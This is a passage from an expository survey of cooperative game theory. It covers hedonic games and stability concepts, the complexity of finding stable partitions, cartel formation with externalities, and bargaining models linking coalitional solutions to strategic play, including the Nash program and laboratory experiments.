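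Independence of irrelevant alternatives is also open to dispute. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving players gains in proportion to the most each could hope for. The seller's best possible average is 4 and the buyer's is 3, so under their solution the seller gets about 2.77 and the buyer about 2.08, with high quality one day in thirteen. Suppose a new law bans low quality. Nash's solution stays at (3, 2), because the two would not have chosen low quality anyway. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both now get 2.25, because the most the seller can hope for falls to 3. Whether the seller should lose by the ban depends on whether an option the two would never have used entitled the seller to more.

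## Which groups form and last

The core tests divisions of what the grand coalition earns, and the Shapley value picks one, so both assume that everyone joins. Without that assumption, theorists have to explain which groups the players form. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, separate this question from enforcement. Even if firms planning a cartel are certain that a court will enforce the contract, each still has to decide whether to sign it. A firm thinking of staying out must predict whether the others will form a smaller cartel without it. Because this is hard to predict, it helps to begin with groups that don't affect outsiders.

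### Games where only company matters

In a hedonic game, each player ranks the groups they could belong to, regardless of how outsiders group themselves, and nobody can pay anyone to join or leave. The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Drèze and Greenberg, 1980), which gave players preferences over both the goods they consume and the group they belong to. Later authors mostly dropped the goods. This version suits people choosing flatmates or research partners, where there is no shared payoff to divide.

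Theorists use several tests of whether a partition is stable:

- **Core-stable:** no set of players would all prefer a group of their own to the groups they are in.
- **Nash-stable:** no player would prefer to move to another existing group, or to be alone, while everyone else stays put.
- **Individually stable:** no player can make such a move and gain without making a member of the group they join worse off.

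Every Nash-stable partition is individually stable, because the third test gives the receiving group a veto and so allows fewer moves.

Suppose a guest wants the company of a host who wants to be alone. The host leaves if they are together, and the guest joins the host if they are apart. *Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players* (Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga, 2011) gives this as an example of a two-player game with no Nash-stable partition. Being apart is individually stable, since the host would refuse the guest, and core-stable, since the two would never both choose to be a pair.

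The veto does not always help. Suppose three people each prefer a different partner:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | With 2 | With 3 | Alone | All three |
| Person 2 | With 3 | With 1 | Alone | All three |
| Person 3 | With 1 | With 2 | Alone | All three |

If persons 1 and 2 pair up, person 2 would rather be with person 3, who is alone and would rather be with person 2. Person 3 then leaves for person 1, who leaves for person 2, and the cycle repeats. Everyone would leave the group of three, and any two people on their own would pair up, so no partition passes any of the three tests. The majority game also had endless outbidding, but there the players could change their offers, while here the cycle comes from fixed preferences.

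The cycle stops if the person left behind can also veto the move. A partition is contractually individually stable if nobody can gain by moving without making someone in the old or new group worse off. Any pair then lasts, since person 1, for example, would refuse to let person 2 go. But the same rule would also let the guest stop the host from leaving.

A partition can also be Nash-stable without being core-stable. Suppose three musicians each most prefer playing as a trio, then alone, then as a duo. If all three are playing alone, none of them wants to join one other, so the partition is Nash-stable. It is not core-stable, because all three would be better off forming the trio together.

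### Choosing a room

A partition of the players into groups is Nash-stable exactly when it results from a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of a simple strategic-form game. In this game, n players each pick one of n rooms, and each player's payoff depends only on who else is in the same room. A player who switches rooms while the others stay put either joins an existing group or ends up alone, and these are exactly the moves that the Nash test allows. A player who shares a room can always find an empty one, because n players cannot fill n rooms if two of them share. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) uses the same picture, with consultants choosing which project rooms to enter.

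For the guest and the host, with 1 for getting their wish and 0 otherwise, the game is:

| | Host picks room A | Host picks room B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guest picks room A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Guest picks room B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

This is Matching Pennies, whose only equilibrium is for both players to choose a room by tossing a coin. Every hedonic game has an equilibrium of this kind, because if everyone picks a room at random, all rooms offer the same chance of any given company and nobody gains by favouring one. Cohen points out that this equilibrium does not depend on the players' preferences, so Nash's existence theorem is little help in predicting who ends up with whom.

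The room game also gives the host no way to refuse a guest. A host who could lock the door would be safe from the guest, and a modeller who thinks people can refuse newcomers has to add that move.

Preferences are additive if each player assigns a number to every other player and rates a group by the sum of the numbers for its other members. They are also symmetric if any two players assign each other the same number. Anna Bogomolnaia and Matthew Jackson proved in 2002 that a Nash-stable partition always exists when preferences are additive and symmetric. Their proof uses the sum of the numbers for all pairs who share a group. When a player moves to a group they prefer, only that player's pairs change, so the sum rises by exactly what the player gains. There are finitely many partitions, so these moves must eventually stop, and the resulting partition is Nash-stable.

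For example, suppose players 1 and 2 rate each other 2, players 2 and 3 rate each other 3, and players 1 and 3 rate each other −4. Everyone starts alone. Player 1 joins player 2, and the total is 2. Player 2 then leaves for player 3, and the total rises to 3. Player 1 would get 2 − 4 = −2 by following, so no one moves again. The guest and the host violate the symmetry condition because the guest rates the host positively and the host rates the guest negatively.

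Aziz and colleagues prove that an individually stable partition always exists when players judge a group by their favourite member. Under that rule the three-way cycle disappears, because all three people can be with their favourite by staying in one group.

### How hard stability is to find

Even when a stable partition exists, it is a poor prediction if nobody can find it. Ten players can form 115,975 partitions, and the number grows very fast as players are added. Computer scientists have therefore asked which stable partitions an algorithm can find quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. For additive preferences, the overview in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) and Cohen's summary give the following results.

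| Test | Is there always a stable partition? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-stable | Only under conditions such as symmetry | Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete |
| Individually stable | No | Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete |
| Contractually individually stable | Yes | A quick algorithm finds one |
| Core-stable | No | Deciding whether one exists is harder still |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. Symmetry guarantees that a Nash-stable partition exists, but finding one is PLS-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in a large class of searches for a solution that no small change improves.

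These are worst cases. Bullinger and colleagues also report a 2024 result that, when preferences are drawn at random, individually stable partitions exist and are quick to find, while Nash-stable ones very probably do not exist. So in a typical large group with unrelated tastes, the existence of a stable partition probably depends on the veto.

Real players change groups when they see a better one, rather than following an algorithm. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) studies whether such moves lead to a stable partition. It is NP-hard to decide whether some sequence of moves from a given partition reaches a stable one, and also NP-hard to decide whether some sequence goes on forever. Both results hold for additive preferences and for two versions in which players care about the average value of their group's members. They also hold when the old and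 new groups vote on moves, even with a 99% approval threshold, unless the rule requires unanimity in both groups.

The proof uses a game that cycles, like the one in which the guest follows the host from room to room. Zech and Bullinger connect it to a second set of players whose moves encode a puzzle: choosing three-item sets from a list so that they cover every item exactly once. If the moves solve the puzzle, they free a player to join the cycling game and stop the cycle. Anyone who could predict the moves could therefore solve the puzzle, which is NP-complete.

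When both the group a player leaves and the group they join can veto a move, the moves always stop, because each one raises the total payoff. However, Zech and Bullinger construct games with additive preferences in which the number of moves grows exponentially with the size of the game. If everyone starts alone, a short sequence of moves to the same final partition always exists. Each group in that partition contains exactly one member who never moved, and the others could have joined that member directly, in one move each. But the proof obtains this sequence by shortening a longer one, and nobody knows a quick way to find it directly.

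Limits on group size can leave no stable partition. Suppose a teacher asks four students to work in groups of two or three. Everyone wants to work with student 1, who likes the other three equally, and those three are indifferent to one another. The students must form two pairs, and one of the two not paired with student 1 will then join student 1's pair. No one objects, because student 1 gains and both student 1's partner and the student left behind are indifferent. No allowed partition is therefore stable, even if both the group a student leaves and the group the student joins can veto the move. If the teacher bans moves that leave a group too small, every pairing is stable. Bullinger and colleagues prove that under such a ban, a Nash-stable partition always exists if preferences are symmetric and additive and some partition fits the size limits.

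For the core, even checking a given partition can be hard, because any of the possible groups might block it, and 30 players have more than a billion of them. Rothe and Schlotter (2025), in *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, prove that this check is hard for several kinds of players who care about their friends' payoffs as well as their own. (The technical term is coNP-complete, which means that an objection is quick to verify but hard to rule out.)

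Their example also shows that altruism can, oddly, make a group less inclusive when it extends only to friends inside the group. Five people have six friendships: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5. Each person scores a group by adding five points for every friend in it and subtracting one for everyone else in it. In a group of all five, persons 1 to 5 score 8, 14, 14, 14 and 2. Without person 5, the other four score 9, 15, 15 and 9. A selfish person 4 would refuse to drop person 5, because person 4's own score would fall from 14 to 9. Now suppose that each person cares instead about the lowest score among themselves and their friends in the group. Excluding person 5 raises that minimum from 2 to 9 for person 4, who no longer counts person 5's low score, and from 8 to 9 for the other three, so all four gain.

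Players also may not know their own preferences until they have worked together. Cohen studies a firm that must assign consultants to teams using only records of past projects. To find a Nash-stable assignment, the firm needs records covering the team sizes in that assignment and the sizes that would result if one consultant moved.

### When a departure changes everyone's payoff

The three-firm market is not a hedonic game, because a firm's profit depends on what its rivals do. If the members of each group share their profit equally, the market's partition function gives:

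| Partition | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Firms 1 and 2 together | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| All apart | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the firms left behind stay together, then in every partition some firm or group of firms can gain by regrouping. Firm 3 would leave the full cartel to earn 16 instead of 12. Either member of a pair would leave to earn 9 instead of 8. Three separate firms can merge and earn 12 each instead of 9, but only if all three move at once. A firm that joined just one rival would drop from 9 to 8, so staying separate is Nash-stable.

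As with the gamma core, firm 3 stays in the cartel if it expects firms 1 and 2 to split up after it leaves. Two firms that left together would get 8 each as a pair and 9 each if they then split up, so they would also stay in the cartel, and the full cartel holds.

Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, turned these two expectations into two definitions of stability. They used an extension of the Shapley value to calculate what each player could expect to get in every partition. Under delta-stability, the players whom a departing group leaves behind stay together, while under gamma-stability they break up into single players. In both cases, the other groups do not change. Each definition corresponds to a strategic-form game in which each player names a group. In the delta game, everyone who names the same group ends up together, while in the gamma game a group forms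 only if all its members name it. A partition is stable if it results from a strong equilibrium of the corresponding game, in which no set of players can all gain by changing what they name. The three-firm market has no delta-stable partition, and only the full cartel is gamma-stable.

Francis Bloch's *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* describes a more optimistic version, in which players can leave if at least one partition containing their new group would be better for them. In the three-firm market, this version gives the same result as delta.

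### Working out the reaction

Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, objected that such definitions assume the other players' reaction instead of deriving it. In their model, all the players start in one coalition. Any group can leave its coalition to form a new one, but its members cannot return or join players from other coalitions. Members of a coalition can make binding agreements with one another, but the coalitions compete. A departing group expects the others to settle into a partition that is itself stable.

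The definition works upwards from the smallest groups. For three firms:

1. All apart is stable, because nobody can split any further.
2. A pair and a single firm is unstable, because a member of the pair earns 9 instead of 8 by leaving.
3. The full cartel is therefore stable, because a firm that leaves can expect only 9.

The gamma assumption gives the same answer, but it assumes that the pair breaks up, while here the break-up is derived. With more firms, the two approaches can give different answers. For example, if five firms in the same market form m groups, each group earns 144/(m + 1)², which its members share equally.

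| Group sizes | Profit per firm | Stable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Yes | No group can split |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.88 in the pair, 5.76 alone | No | The pair splits to earn 4 each |
| 2, 2, 1 | 4.5 in a pair, 9 alone | Yes | If one pair splits, the other does too, and all earn 4 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 in the trio, 9 alone | No | The trio breaks up to earn 4 each |
| 3, 2 | 5.33 in the trio, 8 in the pair | No | One firm leaves the trio to earn 9 |
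| 4, 1 | 4 in the four, 16 alone | No | The four split into pairs to earn 4.5 each |
| 5 | 7.2 | No | One firm leaves to earn 9 |

A firm that leaves the cartel of five can expect the other four to form two pairs. Each pair holds because its members know that if they split, all five firms would end up separate. The firm that leaves earns 9, which is less than the 16 it would earn if the other four stayed together but more than its 7.2 in the cartel, so the cartel fails. Unequal shares would not prevent this. Any of the five could leave, so each would have to get 9, or 45 in total, and the cartel earns only 36. Ray and Vohra prove more generally that, in markets of this kind, allowing unequal shares does not change which partitions are stable.

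The five firms then earn 27 in total instead of 36, although they have full information and can sign any contract for free. Coase's argument fails here because each firm would rather be the one outside.

Ray and Vohra find that the full cartel is stable with two, three, four or nine firms but not with five to eight, so adding firms does not always make cooperation harder. The full cartel survives when the partitions between it and complete separation are too unstable for a departing firm to rely on. Ray and Vohra left open whether the pattern continues beyond nine firms.

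Their definition still assumes that if several stable partitions could follow a departure, the departing group expects the one it likes best. In the five-firm market, the partition with every firm on its own is also stable, and a firm that feared that outcome would expect a payoff of 4 and stay. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that this assumption is optimistic and see little basis for choosing between it and more cautious versions. It seems reasonable in the five-firm case, because the four firms left behind also prefer two pairs to being apart. The ban on new mergers is harder to accept, since firms that have left a cartel often talk to their rivals again.

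### Forming and surviving

A stability test can show whether a cartel would break up once formed, but not whether the firms would ever form it. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, August 2026) treats these as separate questions, which it calls persistence and arrival. In its model, players can repeatedly sign and cancel agreements, and they care about all their future payoffs.

Agreements can be nested. If firms 1 and 2 have merged, the pair can sign a further agreement with firm 3. Everyone covered by a new agreement must sign it. Heitzig considers two rules for cancelling an agreement. One requires the consent of everyone in the outermost agreement affected, and the other lets a single member cancel. Under both rules, cancelling an agreement also cancels every larger agreement built on it. The signatories share the gain an agreement creates over the situation just before it, and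 each gets a positive fraction.

Because of this sharing rule, the order of signing matters. Suppose the three firms share gains equally. If they all sign one agreement at the start, the total payoff rises from 27 to 36, and each firm's payoff rises from 9 to 12. If firms 1 and 2 merge first, the payoffs are 8, 8 and 16. The full agreement then adds only 4, so the final payoffs are about 9.33, 9.33 and 17.33. Each firm would therefore like the other two to merge first.

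The model requires that players sign or cancel agreements only if they expect to do at least as well as they would by continuing to negotiate. It also rules out a move if some of the players needed for it would all prefer another move that they could make by themselves, including staying put. The model does not specify who proposes what and when, but Heitzig also builds an explicit bargaining game whose equilibria satisfy these conditions as the delay after a failed round approaches zero.

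Once an agreement that covers everyone has formed, it lasts, however patient the players are and whichever cancellation rule applies. Anyone who could gain by cancelling an underlying agreement could have done so before signing the full one, with the consent of no more people than they would need afterwards, and so would not have signed.

This result depends on what cancelling means. Heitzig does not analyse the case in which one member withdraws and the rest stay coordinated. If five firms sign a single agreement and one cancels it, all five act separately and earn 4 each. In Ray and Vohra's version, the firm that leaves can expect the other four to form two pairs, and it earns 9. So the full agreement lasts in Heitzig's model but not in Ray and Vohra's, partly because Heitzig's rules include something close to the gamma assumption.

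Arrival is less certain. Heitzig proves that everyone eventually joins in three cases:

- The players care little enough about the future, and every agreement benefits its signatories when they sign it.
- There are only three players. (If one member can cancel alone, the proof also needs a condition on ties.)
- Every player prefers every version of the full agreement to every partial one.

The three-firm market falls under the second case. It does not meet the third condition, because firm 3 earns 16 when the other two merge but only 12 when all three sign at once.

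Outside these cases, the players might form and cancel partial agreements forever. Using an earlier definition that did not treat staying put as a move, Heitzig found a four-player example in which two pairs take turns forming and dissolving. Each player prefers some version of the full agreement to this cycle, but whenever the players could sign a given version, the ones it favours least refuse. Under the present definition, no cycle can follow a fixed schedule. A player's prospects cannot rise at every step, or fall at every step, and still return to where they started, so at some point a player would rather stop. Nobody has found a cycle with random moves or ruled one out. Numerical searches of two economic models with four players found no cycling.

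Patience helped the three firms cooperate in repeated play, but here it lets each player hold out for a better division, because patient players lose very little when a period passes without full agreement.

The way players share gains matters more than their patience. If they divide the long-run gain from an agreement instead of the current period's gain, and every agreement is worth having for its signatories as a group, then nobody ever profits by cancelling, and n players reach the full agreement in at most n − 1 steps. When shares are based on current gains, players are patient, and any member can cancel alone, Heitzig can neither prove that the full agreement forms nor construct a case in which it does not. Sovereign states negotiating a treaty plausibly meet these three conditions.

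All of this assumes that players can make side payments of any size. Heitzig reports that without them, the argument that groups last still holds, but much of the argument that they form does not.

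## Bargaining models that connect the two forms

Heitzig's conditions determine which agreements players will sign, but they leave open who makes the first offer and what happens after a refusal. Other work specifies these details by modeling the negotiation as a strategic game, in which every offer, acceptance and refusal is one player's move, and compares the equilibrium with the coalition-form solutions.

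Theorists call the work of connecting the two forms the Nash program. The coalition form treats each coalition as a "black box", and the program models the negotiation inside it. In 1953 Nash derived his two-player bargaining solution twice, once from axioms and once from a game in which the players make demands, and thought that each derivation helped to justify the other. He granted that no model could include every bargaining device, so the modeller has to restrict the negotiation while still letting each player use the strength of their position. In *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, Serrano (2004) compares the program to the search for the individual behaviour behind macroeconomics.

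### Two players: demands and alternating offers

In Nash's procedure, two players each demand a share of a dollar at the same time. If the demands total at most a dollar, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Every split that uses up the whole dollar is an equilibrium, so the procedure as it stands does not determine which split the players reach.

Nash then made the players slightly unsure how large the sum is. A player who demands a little more gets a larger payoff if the demands still fit within the sum, but also raises the chance that they do not. In equilibrium, this gain and loss balance for each player, so the ratio of a player's payoff to the extra payoff from a slightly larger share is the same for both players. The same condition identifies the split with the largest product of gains, so the equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the uncertainty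 shrinks.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 procedure uses the passing of time instead of uncertainty:

1. Player 1 proposes a split of the dollar.
2. Player 2 accepts, which ends the game, or refuses.
3. After a refusal, one period passes and player 2 makes the next proposal.
4. The players take turns until one of them accepts. A payoff that arrives one period later is worth only d times as much, where d is between 0 and 1. If they never agree, both get nothing.

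Nash equilibrium again allows too many outcomes. Player 2 could plan to refuse anything below 99 cents, and player 1's best response would be to offer 99. But player 2 would not want to follow this plan if player 1 offered 98. Selten's stricter requirement, that the plans form an equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves, leaves only one outcome.

The economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof. Let M be the most, and m the least, that a proposer can get in any equilibrium of this stricter kind. A player who refuses becomes the proposer one period later, so the responder accepts anything above dM and refuses anything below dm. The proposer therefore gets at least 1 − dM and at most 1 − dm. So M − m is at most d(M − m), which is possible only if M = m, because d is less than 1. Then M = 1 − dM, so the proposer gets 1/(1 + d) and the responder gets d/(1 + d). If d is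 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 cents and the responder about 47. If offers follow each other within minutes, d is almost 1 and the players split the dollar almost equally.

Players who value money differently do not always split equally, but the result still approaches Nash's solution. In equilibrium, a responder is indifferent between accepting a share now and being the proposer next period, when their share would be larger by some premium a. If x₁ and x₂ are the responders' shares, then

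u₁(x₁) = d × u₁(x₁ + a), u₂(x₂) = d × u₂(x₂ + a), and x₁ + x₂ + a = 1.

When proposing first, player 1 gets x₁ + a and player 2 gets x₂ + a. The first two equations imply that both outcomes have the same product of payoffs. As d approaches 1, the premium a disappears and the two outcomes merge. Two splits with equal products can merge only at the split where the product is largest, which is Nash's solution.

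Serrano uses a second procedure to show what kind of threat Nash's solution reflects. Suppose player 2 values each cent beyond the first 50 only half as much as the earlier ones. Rubinstein's players still end up close to an equal split, because neither expects to get much more than half. In Hervé Moulin's 1984 procedure, the players first bid for the right to propose. A player who refuses the proposal can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability equal to the winning bid, and otherwise the talks fail. The result depends on how much each player values the whole dollar, and player 2 now values it less. Player 1 therefore gets 57 cents and player 2 gets 43, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

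### Hart and Mas-Colell: the proposer may have to leave

With three or more players, a refusal can also change who remains at the table. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (1996) built their procedure on this:

1. A random draw picks the proposer, with equal chances for everyone at the table.
2. The proposer offers a division of what the players at the table can earn together.
3. The others reply one after another. If all accept, the division takes effect.
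4. If anyone refuses, a second draw follows. With probability r everyone stays and the procedure restarts. Otherwise the proposer leaves with only what they can earn alone, and the rest start again.

Take the glove game, where person 1 owns the only left glove, and let r = 0, so that a failed proposer always leaves.

| Proposer | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | What a refusal would lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
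| Person 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Persons 2 and 3 cannot make a pair |
| Person 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Persons 1 and 3 have a dollar to divide and expect half each |
| Person 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Persons 1 and 2 have a dollar to divide and expect half each |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** | |

The averages are the Shapley value. Each proposer has to offer the others what they would expect to get without the proposer, and so keeps exactly its own contribution to the group. The averages stay the same for any r below 1. As r approaches 1, all three proposers offer almost the same division, so it makes almost no difference who is drawn to propose.

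The result assumes stationary strategies, in which players respond only to which players remain and the current offer, not to earlier rounds. Without this assumption, bargaining games with three or more patient players often have a vast number of equilibria, because players can reward and punish one another for past replies. In this procedure, the assumption is unnecessary if r is small enough. Vijay Krishna and Serrano showed that with three players, an r of at most 1/2 is small enough.

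### Perry and Reny: anyone can speak at any moment

Person 1 gets only two thirds of a dollar here, although the core of the glove game gives person 1 the whole dollar. If person 2's proposal fails, person 2 leaves the bargaining, and person 3 no longer has a competitor. A procedure that leads to the core has to keep both right-glove owners in the bargaining.

Motty Perry and Philip Reny (1994) built a bargaining model in which time runs continuously and nobody has a turn. At any moment, any player can propose a coalition and a division of its value, or accept the proposal on the table. A proposal binds its members once they have all accepted, and they can then leave and collect their payoffs. Suppose person 1 can earn a dollar with either person 2 or person 3, and is about to agree with person 2 to take 90 cents and leave 10. Person 3 can immediately offer person 1 95 cents and keep 5, person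 2 can improve on that, and the bidding stops only when person 1 gets the whole dollar. Perry and Reny showed that the stationary equilibrium outcomes are exactly the core divisions, provided that every smaller group would also have a non-empty core on its own.

Other procedures reach the core with ordinary turn-taking. In one group of models, players propose in a fixed order, a player who refuses a proposal makes the next one, and delay does not reduce payoffs. The equilibria depend on the order. Rogna's *Coalition Formation and Bargaining Protocols* reports Benny Moldovanu and Eyal Winter's 1995 finding that, when the core is not empty, the divisions that are equilibria for every possible order are exactly those in the core. In Serrano's view, one player in all such models takes the initiative and assembles a coalition, and the modeller then has to cancel the advantage of going first.

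The nucleolus needs a more specialised procedure. Suppose a bankrupt firm has 60 left and its creditors claim 60, 6 and 6. In a 1995 model by Serrano, the creditor with the largest claim proposes a division. Anyone who accepts leaves with their offer. Anyone who refuses pools their offer with the proposer's current share, and the two divide the sum by a rule from the Talmud, under which each concedes whatever exceeds their own claim and they halve the rest. A small creditor who refuses would get 3, because the large creditor claims the whole sum and the small one claims only 6 of it. The proposer therefore offers the small creditors 3 each and keeps 54, which is the nucleolus. If a small creditor proposes first, the nucleolus is not the only equilibrium outcome.

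### A prediction for the majority game

In the majority game, any two of three people can take a dollar, so the core is empty and gives no prediction, but random-proposer bargaining gives one. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, traces this model to Ken Binmore's work on two-player bargaining and to David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model of majority voting. A random draw picks a proposer, who names a coalition and a division of its payoff. If all the coalition's members accept, the deal is final. If anyone refuses, a period passes and a new draw picks the next proposer.

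By symmetry, each person expects 1/3 before the draw. Someone who refuses an offer can expect 1/3 one period later, so they will accept d/3 now. The proposer needs only one partner, so they offer d/3 to one person, keep 1 − d/3, and give the third person nothing. With d = 0.9, the proposer gets 70 cents and the partner gets 30. As the players become more patient, these shares approach 2/3 and 1/3.

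A partner accepts so little because refusing is risky. The person who refuses has one chance in three of proposing and taking 2/3, one in three of being the next partner, and one in three of getting nothing. The excluded person would offer the partner 50 cents, but the deal is final once the partner accepts, so the endless outbidding behind the empty core never starts. In a parliament of 101 members, the proposer would buy 50 votes at about a hundredth of the budget each and keep just over half.

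Most of this advantage disappears if the person who refuses becomes the next proposer, because a partner can then hold out for d times the proposer's payoff. As in Rubinstein's game, the proposer gets 1/(1 + d) and the partner d/(1 + d), which is almost half each for patient players. Half each is the division in von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set of equal pairs. Montero points out that this rule favours responders so strongly that it can produce equal shares even when one seller faces several buyers. In the glove game, person 1 would split the dollar evenly with one of the right-glove owners.

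### Does free bargaining end efficiently?

According to an old argument, usually credited to Coase, the bargaining procedure should affect only how players divide the gains. If talks are about to end with less than the largest possible total, some other agreement would give every player more. When everyone knows all the payoffs, anyone can propose, and contracts cost nothing, somebody will propose that agreement and nobody will have a reason to refuse. So the talks cannot end with less than the largest total. Ray and Vohra note that much of coalitional theory takes this conclusion for granted.

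Their own five-firm market was a counterexample, but in that market, a firm that stayed out of the others' cartel gained from it. In *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (1993), Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta found that the argument can fail even if a coalition's value does not depend on outsiders. In their model, a proposer names a coalition and a division. If all its members accept, they leave the bargaining for good, and the others continue. Otherwise, the first player to refuse makes the next proposal after a delay.

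Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements II*, uses an example with an employer and two workers to explain how bargaining can lead to an inefficient outcome. The employer can produce 1 with either worker and slightly more, say 1.3, with both. Nobody can produce anything without the employer. A worker who refuses an offer can make the next one, so when the players are patient, each worker holds out for about 1/2. The employer keeps about 1/2 after hiring one worker but only about 0.3 after hiring both, so the employer hires one and the extra 0.3 is never produced.

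The core of this game includes shares of 0.8 for the employer and 0.25 for each worker, so the waste does not come from a conflict that no division could settle. The second worker would rather take 0.1 than nothing, but cannot promise in advance not to hold out for more once the employer makes an offer. The employer has to pay for this bargaining power, so its own gain from hiring the second worker is smaller than the total gain, and it bases its decision on its own gain. If the employer could make all the offers and the workers could only accept or reject them, the employer would hire both and keep the whole surplus.

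Ray shows that in games where merging always adds something, patient players reach the largest total, whoever proposes first, if and only if no coalition earns more per member than the grand coalition. The employer and one worker average 0.5, while all three average about 0.43, so the condition fails. If the second worker added more than 0.5, all three would average more than a pair, and the employer would hire both. Ray also shows that if at least one first proposer still leads to an efficient outcome as players become very patient, the payoffs approach a division in the core. An empty core therefore rules out efficiency in such games, but a non-empty core does not guarantee it.

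Bargaining can also waste time. In another of Ray's examples, four players can form only pairs. A pair with player 1 earns 50, and any other pair earns 100. At the start, any partner will want almost 50 from player 1, because they could get that much by pairing with one of the others. Player 1 does better to make an offer that the others are sure to refuse, let two of them leave together, and then split 50 with the one who remains.

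Choosing proposers at random removes some of these delays but not the inefficiency. Montero's example has three players who earn 9 together, 8 in a pair and nothing alone. If everyone always proposed the full coalition, each would expect 3. A patient proposer would then keep 3 of the 9 after giving two partners 3 each, but 5 of the 8 after giving one partner 3. Proposers therefore form pairs, which earn 1 less than the full coalition.

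Neither rule always gives the players a higher total. Suppose five players can earn 5 as a pair, 14 as a trio, 18 as a group of four and 19 all together. If the player who refuses an offer makes the next one, a trio forms and then a pair, for a total of 19. If proposers are chosen at random, four players form a group that earns 18 and the fifth gets nothing. In other examples from Montero, the players earn more in total when proposers are chosen at random.

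The weak point of all these counterexamples is the assumption that a coalition, once formed, can never admit anyone else. A real employer who has hired one worker can hire another next month, and the two already at the firm could offer the newcomer part of the extra 0.3. Ray and Vohra report that renegotiation can restore efficiency under certain conditions, for example when coalitions do not affect outsiders, but not in general. The Coasean argument is therefore fairly convincing where agreements can be renegotiated and outsiders are unaffected, but much weaker for mergers that nobody can undo or cartels whose rivals profit by staying out.

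### Reaching the core without an umpire

Each procedure so far assumes that an accepted offer is binding. Nash said his model needed "a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". Two results derive divisions in the core from strategic games that include no negotiation.

Aumann proved the older result in 1959. It uses strong equilibrium, in which no group can deviate to the benefit of all its members. If players repeat a game forever and care about their long-run averages, the payoffs they can reach in strong equilibrium are exactly the core of the game played once. Aumann's Nobel lecture refers only to the core, but the exact version is the beta-core, which is based on what outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from getting. The others can keep punishing a coalition that deviates, but the coalition can adjust to the punishment, so it can count on its beta value in the long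 run. If the agreed payoffs match this value for every coalition, none gains by deviating.

In the three-firm market, a firm or a pair has a beta value of 0, so every non-negative division of the 36 is possible when the market repeats. Firm 1 could make 6 units every year while the others stay idle because they expect it to flood the market if they start producing. The market has no strong equilibrium when it is played only once. For this reason, Aumann considers repetition a realisation of the Nash program. The result also has the main weakness of the beta value, because strong equilibrium does not require that the punishment be worth carrying out.

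The newer result does not require the game to be repeated. *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (Hoefer, 2010) studies players who each need certain facilities. A player's strategy is a list of how much they will pay towards each facility. A facility is built if the payments cover its cost, and a player whose needs are not met suffers a prohibitive loss.

Every strong equilibrium of this game has the lowest possible total cost, and the players' payments are in the core. If the players were paying more than the cheapest solution costs, they could all switch to it and cut everyone's payment in the same proportion. If some group were paying more in total than its own facilities would cost, it could build those instead and share the saving.

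The three towns that need water plants fit this model. Building separately, for 100 million dollars in total, is a Nash equilibrium, because no town can pay for a larger plant alone without spending more. It is not a strong equilibrium, because all three could build the joint plant for 80 million. If they pledge 10, 25 and 45 million to the joint plant, or any other split of the cost that is in the core, no group can do better.

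Hoefer also finds that a non-empty core guarantees a strong equilibrium when players must cover their needs by choosing from a list of facilities, as the towns do, and in several problems of where to locate facilities. The guarantee fails in some network-building problems. In these, the total cost can be split among the players so that no group would do better on its own, but however the payments are assigned to individual links, some group can gain by changing its payments together.

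### Bargaining in the laboratory

In his last years Nash worked on the agencies method, a procedure in which a player can accept another as their agent, who then bargains for both. In 2012 Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten published an experiment in which groups of three played such games repeatedly, and the final agent divided what the group had earned. The method was quite successful at getting groups to cooperate. In single rounds, a strong player acting as agent often took a share close to the Shapley value or the nucleolus. Over all rounds, payoffs were much closer to equal. An agent who takes a large share in one round risks losing the others' cooperation in later rounds, so repetition moves the division away from the Shapley value and the nucleolus.

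Michela Chessa, Nobuyuki Hanaki, Aymeric Lardon and Takashi Yamada compared Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure with one by Eyal Winter. In theory, both yield the Shapley value on average. In Winter's procedure, players take turns naming the payment they want for joining a coalition, and a later player can form one by meeting earlier demands. Hart and Mas-Colell's offers were better at bringing everyone into an efficient agreement. Winter's demands produced divisions that better reflected the players' power when the full coalition formed. The shared equilibrium prediction was therefore a poor guide to which procedure would work better for a given purpose.

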